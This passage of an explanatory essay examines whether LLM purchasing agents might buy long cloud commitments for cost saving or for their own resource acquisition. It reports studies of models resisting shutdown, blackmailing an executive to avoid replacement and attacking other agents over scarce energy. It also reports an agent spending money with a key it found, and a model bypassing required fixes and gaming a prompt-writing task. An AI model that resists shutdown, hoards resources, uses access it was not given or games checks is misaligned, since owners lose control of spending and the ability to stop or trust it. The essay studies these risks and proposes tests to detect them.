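which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Someone who wants $1,200 in a year in place of $1,000 now would want $2,488 in five years on the exponential curve, but only $2,000 on the hyperbolic one.

GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Among the other models, larger ones fit the hyperbolic curve better. People also tend to discount hyperbolically. A hyperbolic buyer needs a higher rate of return to pay a few months early than to pay years early, which makes long prepayments relatively more attractive. The result covers only models that answered consistently, because Mazeika and colleagues left the others out of the main analysis.

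Fish and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single rate of 6.7% described GPT-4o's choices fairly well, with a consistency score of 0.87 out of 1. They had the model decide for a user and explain its reasoning, and never offered more than $250 later in place of $100 now. Mazeika and colleagues instead asked models to name the outcome they preferred by answering with only a letter, and offered up to 30 times the immediate sum.

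In a third study, GPT-4o hardly had a time preference. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) showed 12 models a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to reply with only the number of the first choice in which it would wait. GPT-4o's answers to the same query varied so much that the researchers compared it to a random number generator. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, whatever the context.

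It seems safest to treat a fitted rate as specific to both the model and the question format. An agent comparing plans on a seller's website faces another format, so its rate there could differ from all three.

### Patient compared with whom?

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-question test designed for people to small models from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people did. The test measures delays in days, though, and over a year the models' rates are still steep. At those rates, $100 a year away is worth only about $39 to $63 today, compared with $17 for people and about $94 at the 6.7% annual rate that Fish and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

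Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, asked the larger Qwen3-32B, as a user might, whether to take one sum now or another later ("I have an offer to take ... What should I choose?"). Over delays from an hour to ten years, the later sum had to be, on average, 2.67 times the immediate one before the model recommended waiting. A buyer who discounts at a constant 6% a year would require an average of about 1.11 times over the same delays.

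Mráz and Shenk turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may explain some of the impatience. But reasoning doesn't reliably make models more patient. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues allowed reasoning, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters became less patient, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

Some small models may not have a usable time preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama and Olmo families on choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week. Someone with a regular time preference should require a bigger premium for a longer wait, but only the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 clearly showed this pattern. The 4-billion-parameter version appeared to require less compensation for longer waits.

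The questions may partly explain these results. The premiums for waiting were so large that a chooser with a 6% annual discount rate would have waited in almost every case, so the questions measure little about a patient model except its mistakes. Even so, a model shouldn't be choosing payment plans if it takes $11 today over $25 next week and its choices are unrelated to the length of the wait.

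### Wording and model generation

Fish and colleagues added an irrelevant detail, one of 36 names for the user, to the question they asked six models. The name had no significant effect on the fitted rates, and differences between the models explained 97.9% of the variation.

Telling a model to focus on the future or the present can greatly change its choices, but only if the model interprets the instruction correctly. Mazyaki and colleagues told their models to be "future-oriented" in one condition and "present-oriented" in another. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, both built to reason before answering, shifted by close to 0.33 between the two, the largest shift possible on the study's scale. The other ten models did not come close, and some, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini also chose more patiently when told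 to act as a finance minister, and less patiently when told they were living through a disaster. If that carries over to purchases, a system prompt that describes a company in crisis could make an agent avoid upfront payments even if the prompt includes no instructions about how to pay.

In the data from Fish and colleagues, newer models were more consistent but not steadily more patient. The rates for Anthropic's models fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, while the rates for Google's rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Upgrading an agent's model could therefore change how the agent pays its owner's bills. The newest models in that test are a year old.

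Researchers can also change a model's patience by altering its internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text). Mráz and Shenk recorded this activity in Qwen3-32B on short-term and long-term answers and calculated the average difference. Adding that difference while the model wrote its advice lowered the multiple required for it to recommend waiting from 2.67 to 1.12, while subtracting it raised the multiple to 8.34. These interventions were large and require access to the model's internals, which owners of agents built on commercial models don't normally have.

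### A payoff that arrives too late

The most relevant result for the eight-month project comes from a test of deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and one that paid at least $100,000 in ten years. In the key questions, a payment counted only if it arrived by a deadline, set between one and five years away, so the larger sum was worthless. A three-year discount presents the project with a similar choice, since much of the saving comes after the project has ended.

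The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose the worthless option about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order in which the two options were listed. Raising the payoff to $500,000 made almost no difference. Frontier models did far better, with the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 choosing correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a crude rule that stopped working for longer deadlines.

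A current frontier model given an eight-month project deadline will probably disregard savings after that date. A small, cheap model may not, and an owner trying to save money might well choose one to do the buying. The test stated the deadline in the question, so it doesn't show whether an agent would look for one.

### Keeping commitments for 200 days

An agent that makes a long commitment has to remember it, check later purchases against it, and notice when it has stopped being worthwhile. *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in November 2026. Seven models each ran a simulated shop that rented out tents, sleeping bags and other outdoor equipment. Over 200 days, the shop received about 1,100 reservation requests. Accepting a booking committed the agent to it, and the agent paid compensation if it cancelled. The agent could also buy and sell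 equipment, with a fixed limit on the capital tied up in it. Each day began with a fresh session, so the agent knew about its earlier decisions only from the shop's records and its own notes.

Huang and colleagues compared the agents with Calendar, a simple program with fixed prices and restocking targets. It accepts a booking that should make money if the equipment should be available. The table gives averages over two simulated worlds. The middle column shows the gain in the business's value, and the last shows the share of bookings the shop honoured, excluding those customers cancelled.

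| Agent | Value created (yuan) | Bookings honoured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 2,557 | 96% |
| Calendar (simple rule) | 1,120 | 92% |
| GPT 6 Luna | 947 | 94% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 736 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 636 | 91% |
| Kimi K3 | 155 | 81% |
| GLM 5.2 | −231 | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −573 | 79% |

Only GPT 6.1 Sol beat the rule in both worlds. Luna and MiMo each beat it in one. Each model ran only once in each world, so the order in the middle of the table could easily change with more runs.

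Several of the failures would be expensive in an agent that buys cloud plans. Returned equipment needs cleaning and can't go out again until the next day at the earliest. DeepSeek often applied this rule correctly, but late in one season it saw that it would have only one usable chair for a booking that needed three, because the others were due back the same day. Because it had already confirmed the booking, it concluded that same-day reuse must be allowed. It passed this conclusion on to the next day's session, and the chairs were still in the cleaning queue when the customer arrived. An agent could similarly take an existing three-year plan as proof that somebody had checked how long the project would last.

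Even the best agent, Sol, sometimes failed to check a new commitment against an earlier one. It accepted two bookings for its only long-running lantern on overlapping dates, though it had looked up the first booking before accepting the second. A purchasing agent that made this mistake might buy a savings plan for machines that another plan already covered.

Luna was slow to reconsider what it had. It owned comfort chairs that cost about 103 yuan each, and worked out how to buy a similar type at about 36 yuan by selling something else. Two weeks later it reviewed the expensive chairs and decided to keep them, citing their past income and future prospects, without revisiting its earlier idea. It bought the cheaper chairs more than two months after first assessing them. An agent this slow would miss AWS's seven-day deadline for returning a savings plan. If it also relied on past savings when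 reviewing its commitments, it would approve the three-year plan in the eight-month example.

The agents handled an exit much better once they faced the conflict directly. DeepSeek, which did worst overall, had two bookings that needed the same sleeping bag and pad. It compared the rents and the cancellation charges, paid 7.86 yuan to cancel a booking worth 13.20, and kept one worth 73.50. This suggests that an agent could work out whether to return or resell a plan if something prompted it to check, though its own notes may not be enough to do so.

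Other business simulations found similar weaknesses in somewhat older models. *YC-Bench* (2026) reports that only 3 of 12 models increased their starting capital, and that models often worked out the right strategy but didn't carry it out. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a test of managing a company's resources, 16% of runs lasted the full 132 months. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had agents run a software start-up for 500 days and decide, among other things, how much computing capacity to buy. Three models ended with more money than they started with, but none matched a simple rule-based program. Sol's results suggest that the best models have since surpassed that kind of program, at least in a rental shop.

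### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have offered language-model agents a choice between a monthly and an annual plan, or between on-demand and reserved capacity. Tests about cloud bills tend to concern something other than payment terms. *Tev* (2026) includes a task where an agent looks for savings among 430 AWS resources, but the waste it describes consists of things like an idle network gateway and an unused address.

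*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports the nearest test, in which web agents could subscribe to one of three newspaper tiers that differed in price but offered no choice of term. When they subscribed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the cheapest tier about 80% of the time and GPT-4o 57%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash took the most expensive digital tier 74% of the time. Asked separately about an existing subscription, GPT-4o recommended keeping it in 8 of 10 runs, Claude in 9 and Gemini in all 10. The sample is small and the models are old, but the results hint that a plan may continue by default once an agent has bought it.

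Page layout could also sway the choice. The 2025 study *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* reports that web agents fell for a single manipulative design feature 41% of the time, and that the more capable agents were the most vulnerable. A seller might therefore sell more annual plans by preselecting them, whatever the agents' time preferences.

An owner can reasonably infer from the existing studies that a recent frontier model will follow a stated interest rate and respect a stated deadline. The studies don't show how an agent weighs a discount against the chance that the owner will stop needing the purchase, because none of them varied that chance. They also can't show whether an agent that commits for three years has calculated the expected cost or just noticed the lowest monthly price.

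A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give agents a price list like the one in the eight-month example and vary the yearly chance that the project stops. An agent that minimised expected cost would switch from the three-year plan to one-year plans when that chance reached about 32%, and to paying on demand at about 53%. The researchers could also vary the wording of the instruction, the order of the plans and the discount for paying upfront. In some runs, they would put the end date only in a project file that the agent had to open. A second session a few days later, with the project cancelled and the return window still open, would show whether the agent undid the purchase.

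## When would a long commitment serve the agent rather than its owner?

When the eight-month project ends, the three-year plan still has 28 months to run. An agent gains from those months only if it still has a goal to pursue and can still use what it bought. If instrumental convergence is right, most capable agents would want resources like these. The idea has serious critics, and when applied to purchases, it often implies that the agent should keep the money.

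### Why almost any goal might call for resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It would also prefer to get resources early, because it could then use them for longer.

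Bostrom (2012) named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that an agent can have a reason to stay in operation even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, and that even a small goal can give it a reason to seek more resources. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as doing so had no downside and it had nothing better to do. Similarly, an agent could use the 28 spare months to keep checking work it had already finished.

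In the paperclip example, though, extra resources don't count against the agent's goal. An agent that really tries to minimise its owner's costs counts every unneeded month as a loss, so its goal gives it a reason not to hoard. It would have a reason to stay in operation only if it expected to save the owner more money later than it cost to run.

Bostrom also notes two limits that matter for today's agents. If an agent can't easily acquire resources, getting more may not be worth the effort. And because people can copy software, an agent may not need any particular machine to survive. A server contract is worth less to an agent if another copy can finish the job elsewhere.

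### Counting an agent's options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They define an agent's power in a situation *s* as its average ability to achieve many different goals from there:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] × E[*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R* is a goal that gives every situation a reward, and *V* is the most reward the agent can collect from situation *s* onwards. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over possible goals. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change the situation it is already in, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

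Suppose each situation is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one situation forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can choose between two situations and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With *n* situations to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1).

Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is the best move for most goals. "Most" here means that if you take any goal and swap its rewards among the situations in every possible way, the larger set of options is better for at least as many of the resulting goals as the smaller set is. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single situation with no way out, so avoiding it is better for most goals.

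These proofs cover only agents that always act optimally, in environments with a finite number of situations. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including any based on the expected utility of outcomes.

Tarsney drops the assumption that an agent collects rewards step by step. He instead compares the outcomes, and the probabilities of outcomes, that each choice makes available. If one choice offers everything another does and something more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to take it. Money, energy and computing power come close to a stronger case, in which having more of a resource lets the agent pursue any goal more effectively, and it would almost certainly choose to have more.

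However, Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices and still predict which one an agent with an unknown goal will prefer. An agent that is happy with nearly any outcome mainly wants to be able to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the few outcomes it likes. So when one choice protects against bad outcomes and the other improves the chance of a great one, we can't say which gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goal. The theory predicts behaviour better when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, but no server contract offers that.

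### The critics and the replies

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes in *Instrumental Divergence* between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would be useful to many people, but few try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to gather resources.

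Gallow then asks what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. It would have no better than even odds of choosing acts that promote its survival or acquire resources. It would lean towards acts that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, and give it more choices later.

Clark replies in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that the incentive to avoid being stopped doesn't depend on random desires. If a goal needs another month of operation, stopping the agent today makes the goal harder to reach, whatever the goal is. By that argument, an agent working on the eight-month project has a reason to avoid interruption in the fifth month but not in the ninth.

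Clark limits the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in human correction. An agent unsure of what its owner wants might prefer to let the owner stop it, because the owner may know better. Clark also concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive, but not its strength, isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

Thorstad mainly objects to the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He notes that people often pursue money in moderation. His conclusion is therefore compatible with an agent acquiring a spare server, but two of his objections to counting options also apply to small purchases.

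In the first, he imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless situations, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the number of options were all that mattered, most agents would enter. If they would stay out because the situations are so alike, then the number of options doesn't explain their behaviour. Similarly, a plan that covers a hundred nearly identical machines gives an agent little more than a plan that covers one.

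Thorstad's second objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearranged versions of it. He isn't likely to harm an old lady crossing the street just because there are many ways to harm her and few ways to help her. Training similarly makes some goals much more likely than others, so the goals of an agent trained to be helpful and told to save money are far from random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals, but warn that this may be hard.

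### Would the agent rather have the cash?

None of these papers discusses cloud contracts, so what follows is reasoning from their theories rather than a finding about real agents.

An agent that wants to keep its options open should normally prefer cash to a three-year plan. The plan provides one kind of service, while cash can buy many things, including the same plan next month if the offer is still available.

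But an owner can usually withdraw an agent's funds. Suppose the agent can either buy a plan for one service, which nobody can then cancel, or keep cash that could later buy any one of *n* services. The owner withdraws the cash before the agent can spend it with probability *w*. As in the earlier example, each outcome, including having no service, is worth a random amount between 0 and 1.

With the plan, the agent can use the service or not, so its power is 2/3. With cash it has *n* services to choose from and can also buy nothing, which gives a power of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the owner withdraws the money, the agent's power drops to 1/2. The plan and the cash give equal power when

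*w* = 2(*n* − 1)/(3*n*)

| Services the cash could buy | Power if the cash is safe | Chance of withdrawal at which the plan is as good |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 58% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 67% |

If the cash could buy any of eight services, the plan gives the agent more power than keeping the cash only when the chance of losing the money is above 58%. This calculation assumes a random goal, so having nothing is on average no worse than any other outcome, which may seem odd. If having nothing is always the worst outcome, the threshold falls to 44%.

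These are averages over many goals, and an agent with a particular goal could choose differently. An agent that needs exactly the service in the plan should buy it even if there is only a small chance of losing the cash, but the plan is useless to an agent that needs something else.

If the cash is safe, keeping it gives the agent strictly more options than buying the plan. If there is any chance of losing the cash, neither choice contains everything the other offers, because only the plan guarantees the service and only the cash gives a chance of anything else. Tarsney shows that power can't always rank two choices, and none of the paper's four definitions of power ranks one above the other here. Two of the tendencies Gallow identified also conflict, since the plan leaves less to chance and the cash allows more choices later.

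The choice matters less if the agent can return the plan. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move freely between two situations in a single step, its power in them differs by at most 1 − *γ* when rewards range from 0 to 1. For a patient agent, with *γ* close to 1, this difference is close to zero. A plan that the agent can return for a full refund therefore gives it nearly as much power as cash until the return window closes.

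### What could the agent still use?

The calculation assumed that nobody could take the plan away from the agent. In practice, an owner who can't cancel the contract with the seller may still be able to stop the agent from using it. The table shows what would probably happen if the owner withdrew the agent's funds and changed every password the owner knew.

| Purchase | What the owner is left with | What the agent can still use |
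|---|---|---|
| Savings Plan in the owner's account | Any remaining payments, and a discount other teams may use | Nothing |
| Prepaid software in the owner's account | The software until the term ends | Nothing |
| Monthly server in an account the agent controls | Perhaps a final bill | The server, until the seller cuts it off for non-payment |
| Prepaid server in an account the agent controls | No more bills, but perhaps no way to log in | The server, until the term ends or someone closes the account |
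| Prepaid domain in an account the agent controls | The legal rights of a registrant, if the name is in the owner's name | The domain's settings, until the owner recovers the account |

The length of the commitment matters less than who controls the account. A three-year Savings Plan may be the most expensive item in the table, but an agent trying to secure resources for itself would have little reason to buy one, because it only lowers the price of machines that the owner can turn off. A domain for $11 a year could be more useful to the agent, although it can't run programs on a domain alone.

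A prepaid server may not be enough to keep the agent running, because most agents also need a language model that runs on the model developer's computers and is paid for by use. If the owner closes the account with the developer, the server can still run ordinary programs that the agent left on it, but the agent can't plan or respond to anything new.

### People who don't want to waste a prepayment

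A long commitment can also help keep an agent running by making its owner less likely to shut it down. The owner's reluctance is partly sensible, because turning off a prepaid server saves no money.

The other part is the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of money already spent. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer randomly gave some buyers of a university theatre's season tickets an unexpected discount. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price attended about 4.1 of the five plays, compared with about 3.3 for those who got a discount. In the second half, the difference was no longer significant.

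Later evidence is mixed. In *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold a water-treatment product to households in Zambia and gave random discounts to buyers who had already agreed to a price. They found no consistent evidence that people who paid more used the product more.

Neither experiment involved software or a decision about safety. An owner worried about what an agent is doing will probably not keep it running to get full value from a server. The effect seems more likely to matter when an agent is merely unhelpful or no longer needed, and perhaps mostly in the first months after a large payment. A plan with no upfront payment could have the opposite effect, because every bill reminds the owner that the plan exists.

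### An agent built to pay for itself

In most agents, a wish to stay in operation would be an unintended side effect of some other goal. Conway Research made it part of the design of *Automaton*, an open-source project from 2026. Its developers describe an agent that has to earn the money for its own computing and stops running if it can't pay.

When an Automaton first starts, it creates a wallet on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and follows a starting instruction from its creator. It can rent servers, pay for language models and register domains through the developers' cloud service, without a person opening an account. A separate program monitors its balance even while the agent is inactive. As the money runs low, the Automaton switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. When the money is nearly gone, it does as little as possible and looks for any source of income.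 A successful Automaton can start and fund a new one.

An Automaton's written rules put some limits on this. The first forbids harming people and explicitly takes priority over the agent's survival, and the creator can audit every change the agent makes to itself. But the rules don't show how an Automaton behaves when it is about to run out of money.

*Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article in the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, describes the design goal as survival rather than completing tasks, and notes that nobody has verified whether the cloud service works at a meaningful scale. It also reports Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's objection that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI. COAI Research's *Position* discusses the project as a possible step towards gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control.

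Even an Automaton would often have good reason to avoid a long prepayment. If it spent its whole balance on a three-year server, its own rules would require it to stop immediately, with three years of service unused. To survive, it needs a cash reserve. An Automaton also holds its own wallet, so it has less reason than an ordinary agent to prepay in case someone withdraws the money.

Automaton's developers made survival one of its aims, which shows that people will build such agents. Automaton provides no evidence that an agent told to cut a cloud bill would develop the same aim.

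### Do models resist being stopped or take more than they need?

Experiments offer more direct evidence, although the best-known ones are from 2025 and none of them involved buying a long commitment.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the research group Palisade, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that their computer would shut down before they could finish. Several interfered with the shutdown so that they could continue. The rates varied widely with the model and the wording, but in one condition a model interfered in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

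In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, examined models that resisted shutdown when given conflicting instructions to finish a set of problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 clearly that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, the models stopped resisting, so they seem to have been trying to complete their task rather than survive. That explanation is harder to apply to a model that ignored an explicit instruction not to interfere.

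Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the rate is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary work. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test.

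Masumori and Ikegami (2025) studied resources more directly in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* Their simulated agents needed energy to stay alive. When energy was extremely scarce, agents based on the strongest models attacked others for it more than 80% of the time. When agents were told to cross a deadly area to collect treasure, the share that complied fell from 100% to 33%. These results may not carry over to office work, because the simulation resembles many games and stories in which characters fight to survive, and models may have learned to act out that role.

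A purchasing agent's situation is most like the one in the shutdown experiments, where models faced an interruption before finishing a task. The coding agent that reached its subscription limit also kept working on its task by switching to a paid service. An agent like that might buy a longer plan than it needs to avoid an interruption, even if it has no goal of keeping the server running afterwards. The purchase would help the agent finish its task, and the owner would pay for the months left over.

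## How can an observer tell saving from acquisition?

A three-year plan at half the on-demand price appeals both to an agent engaged in ordinary saving and to one engaged in instrumental acquisition. To tell them apart, an observer can change the offer and see whether the agent still buys.

### How much can one purchase prove?

Suppose 1% of purchasing agents are acquirers and the other 99% are savers. At a large discount, 95% of savers and 99% of acquirers buy the long plan. Out of 10,000 agents, 9,405 savers and 99 acquirers would buy it. Seeing an agent buy the long plan therefore raises the probability that it is an acquirer only from 1% to 99 in 9,504, or 1.04%.

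All the figures in the table are invented, but these show how much more an observer can learn from a worse offer.

| Offer | Savers that buy | Acquirers that buy | Chance that a buyer is an acquirer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large discount | 95% | 99% | 1.04% |
| No discount | 5% | 90% | 15% |
| 10% surcharge | 1% | 90% | 48% |

A purchase is stronger evidence of acquisition the more often acquirers buy relative to savers. Acquirers buy 1.04 times as often as savers with the discount, 18 times as often without it and 90 times as often with the surcharge. Even so, an agent that pays the surcharge is slightly more likely to be a saver that made a mistake than an acquirer, because savers are so much more common. If an agent turns down the plan with no discount, the chance that it is an acquirer falls to about 0.1%.

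The answer also depends heavily on the assumed share of agents that are acquirers. If that share were 0.1%, an agent that paid the surcharge would have an 8% chance of being an acquirer. Nobody knows the right figure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, acknowledges the criticism that researchers find worrying behaviour by searching for it, which leaves its frequency in ordinary use unclear.

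### Six ways to change the offer

An observer can test an agent by giving it the same task many times and changing one part of the offer. The six tests below are proposals. Nobody seems to have published any of them for long commitments, though researchers have used the same method to study other behaviour.

| Change | A saver | An acquirer | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the discount or add a surcharge | Pays on demand | Still buys the long plan | The agent expects price rises or needs guaranteed capacity |
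| Add a plan at the same price that the owner can cancel | Takes the new plan | Prefers the one nobody can cancel | The agent misreads or distrusts the refund terms |
| Announce an earlier end date | Commits for less time | Commits for as long or longer | The agent overlooks or doubts the date |
| Let the agent choose who controls the account | Has no preference, or picks the owner | Picks itself | The owner's account is harder to use |
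| Add a shorter plan with a lower monthly price | Takes the shorter plan | Keeps the long one | The agent expects renewals to cost more |
| Leave the agent free to report the term and ask first | Usually does | May not | The owner's instruction discourages questions |

The observer should decide beforehand what would count as acquisition. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, objects that researchers use "scheming" for anything from harmful acts a model was told to perform to those it performs unprompted. "Acquisition" could become just as vague. An agent that rents a spare server so that a crash can't interrupt the eight-month project buys more than the minimum, but it does so for the task. The tests should therefore focus on what the agent buys for the months after the task ends.

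The refund test requires that the owner be able to cancel without the agent's help. If only the agent can cancel, an agent trying to acquire resources would want the refundable plan too, because it could later choose between keeping the server and taking the cash.

The account test works only with something the agent could keep using, such as a prepaid server rather than a Savings Plan. Both accounts should also be equally easy to use, since an agent may just use whatever access it finds, like the coding agent that spent money with a key from a nearby settings file. If the agent picks its own account, the observer can add a monthly fee to that option and see how much of the owner's money the agent will spend to keep control.

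Suppose the seller offers one year at $450 a month and three years at $500 a month. If the need is certain to last three years, three one-year plans cost $16,200 and the three-year plan costs $18,000. But a saver could still sensibly choose the three-year plan if it expected renewals to average more than $525 a month, a rise of 17%. Some buyers of reserved GPU machines saw more than twice that rise in 2026. The observer can rule out this explanation by guaranteeing the renewal price.

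Changing the discount in small steps would give stronger evidence than removing it all at once. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a similar test. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, had to fix many old errors before it could submit a small piece of code, and in 13% of runs it bypassed them. The researchers suspected that it was avoiding effort. If so, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. In the discount test, suppose a machine is needed for 24 of the next 36 months and the only alternative to a three-year plan is on-demand use. A saver should stop buying the plan once the discount falls below a third, while an acquirer's purchases would change much less.

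Whether the agent mentions the term is weak evidence either way. The shopping experiment with final-sale clothing showed that one sentence of instruction can determine whether a model asks before buying. An acquirer may also report the term openly if it expects the owner to like the discount.

The observer could learn more by making the agent write down the end date, the term and the total owed before it can buy. In another of the post's cases, Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to write a prompt to improve a second model's general maths ability, but it often tailored the prompt to the practice problems. It stopped when it had to state after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, so the researchers attributed the behaviour to poor judgement. Similarly, an agent that was trying to save money but had overlooked the eight-month deadline should drop the three-year plan once it has to write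 down the end date.

### Why the end date is especially informative

As the price comparisons showed, a saver should commit for less time when the need will end sooner or is more likely to stop early. An earlier end date gives an acquirer the opposite incentive.

An agent that wants to keep operating may instead respond to bad news about the project by buying the long plan now, if it expects to lose its cash when the project ends. Not every acquirer would do this, because Tarsney showed that the choice can depend on the agent's goals.

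It is hard to think of an innocent reason for an agent to lengthen its commitment on learning that the need will end sooner. An agent that bought a long plan because it expected price rises or a shortage has no use for a machine after the project is over, so it should commit for less time. An agent that can't do the arithmetic, or always buys the longest plan, will probably buy what it bought before. If the commitment stays the same, the agent may be an acquirer, but it may also have ignored the date.

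The observer should count the months paid for beyond the end date rather than the money spent, because an agent with less time might reasonably rent more machines to finish faster.

In a variation, the agent's role ends before the project does. The owner announces that a different agent will take over in month eight and that the work will continue for three years. An agent that is only trying to save money has no reason to act differently, because the three-year plan is still the cheapest. If the agent responds by moving the server to an account that only it controls, saving money can't explain the move.

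The effect of the announcement may depend on where the owner puts it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown to finish a task. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, than in the user's message. An observer should test the announcement of the end date in both places.

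### What it means to buy something for a reason

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that explains why these tests work. An agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

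The definition also covers instrumental goals. A robot that fetches coffee intends each necessary step, including getting the beans and resisting any attempt to switch it off, because it could skip any step that was guaranteed.

An observer can apply the definition to the three-year plan by offering the agent each of the plan's benefits separately. The agent was buying the discount if it drops the plan once it can get the $500 price on a monthly contract. If it drops the plan only once someone promises it a server for the extra 28 months, it was buying access to a server for those months.

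Sometimes neither offer is enough, because the agent has mixed motives. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons alone would have persuaded her. Suppose an agent values the discount at 6 points and the extra months at 6, and counts being tied to one plan as a loss of 4, so the three-year plan is worth 8 points to it. A monthly contract that includes only one of the two benefits is worth 6, so the agent keeps the three-year plan in both tests, and an observer might wrongly conclude that neither benefit mattered. The agent switches only when the monthly contract includes both benefits and is worth 12 points. To handle such cases, Ward and colleagues' full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would change the agent's choice.

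Since nobody can directly inspect what an AI agent believes, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of their definition of intention, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. When they told GPT-4 that a user was considering chewing aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it advised calling for emergency help and not self-treating. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

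The method can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But GPT-4 may have recognised what the text was about only when the user named the explosive. Similarly, telling a purchasing agent that it will have a server anyway could have effects the observer didn't intend, such as making the agent think about who is allowed to use the server.

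### Measuring how well a goal explains the choices

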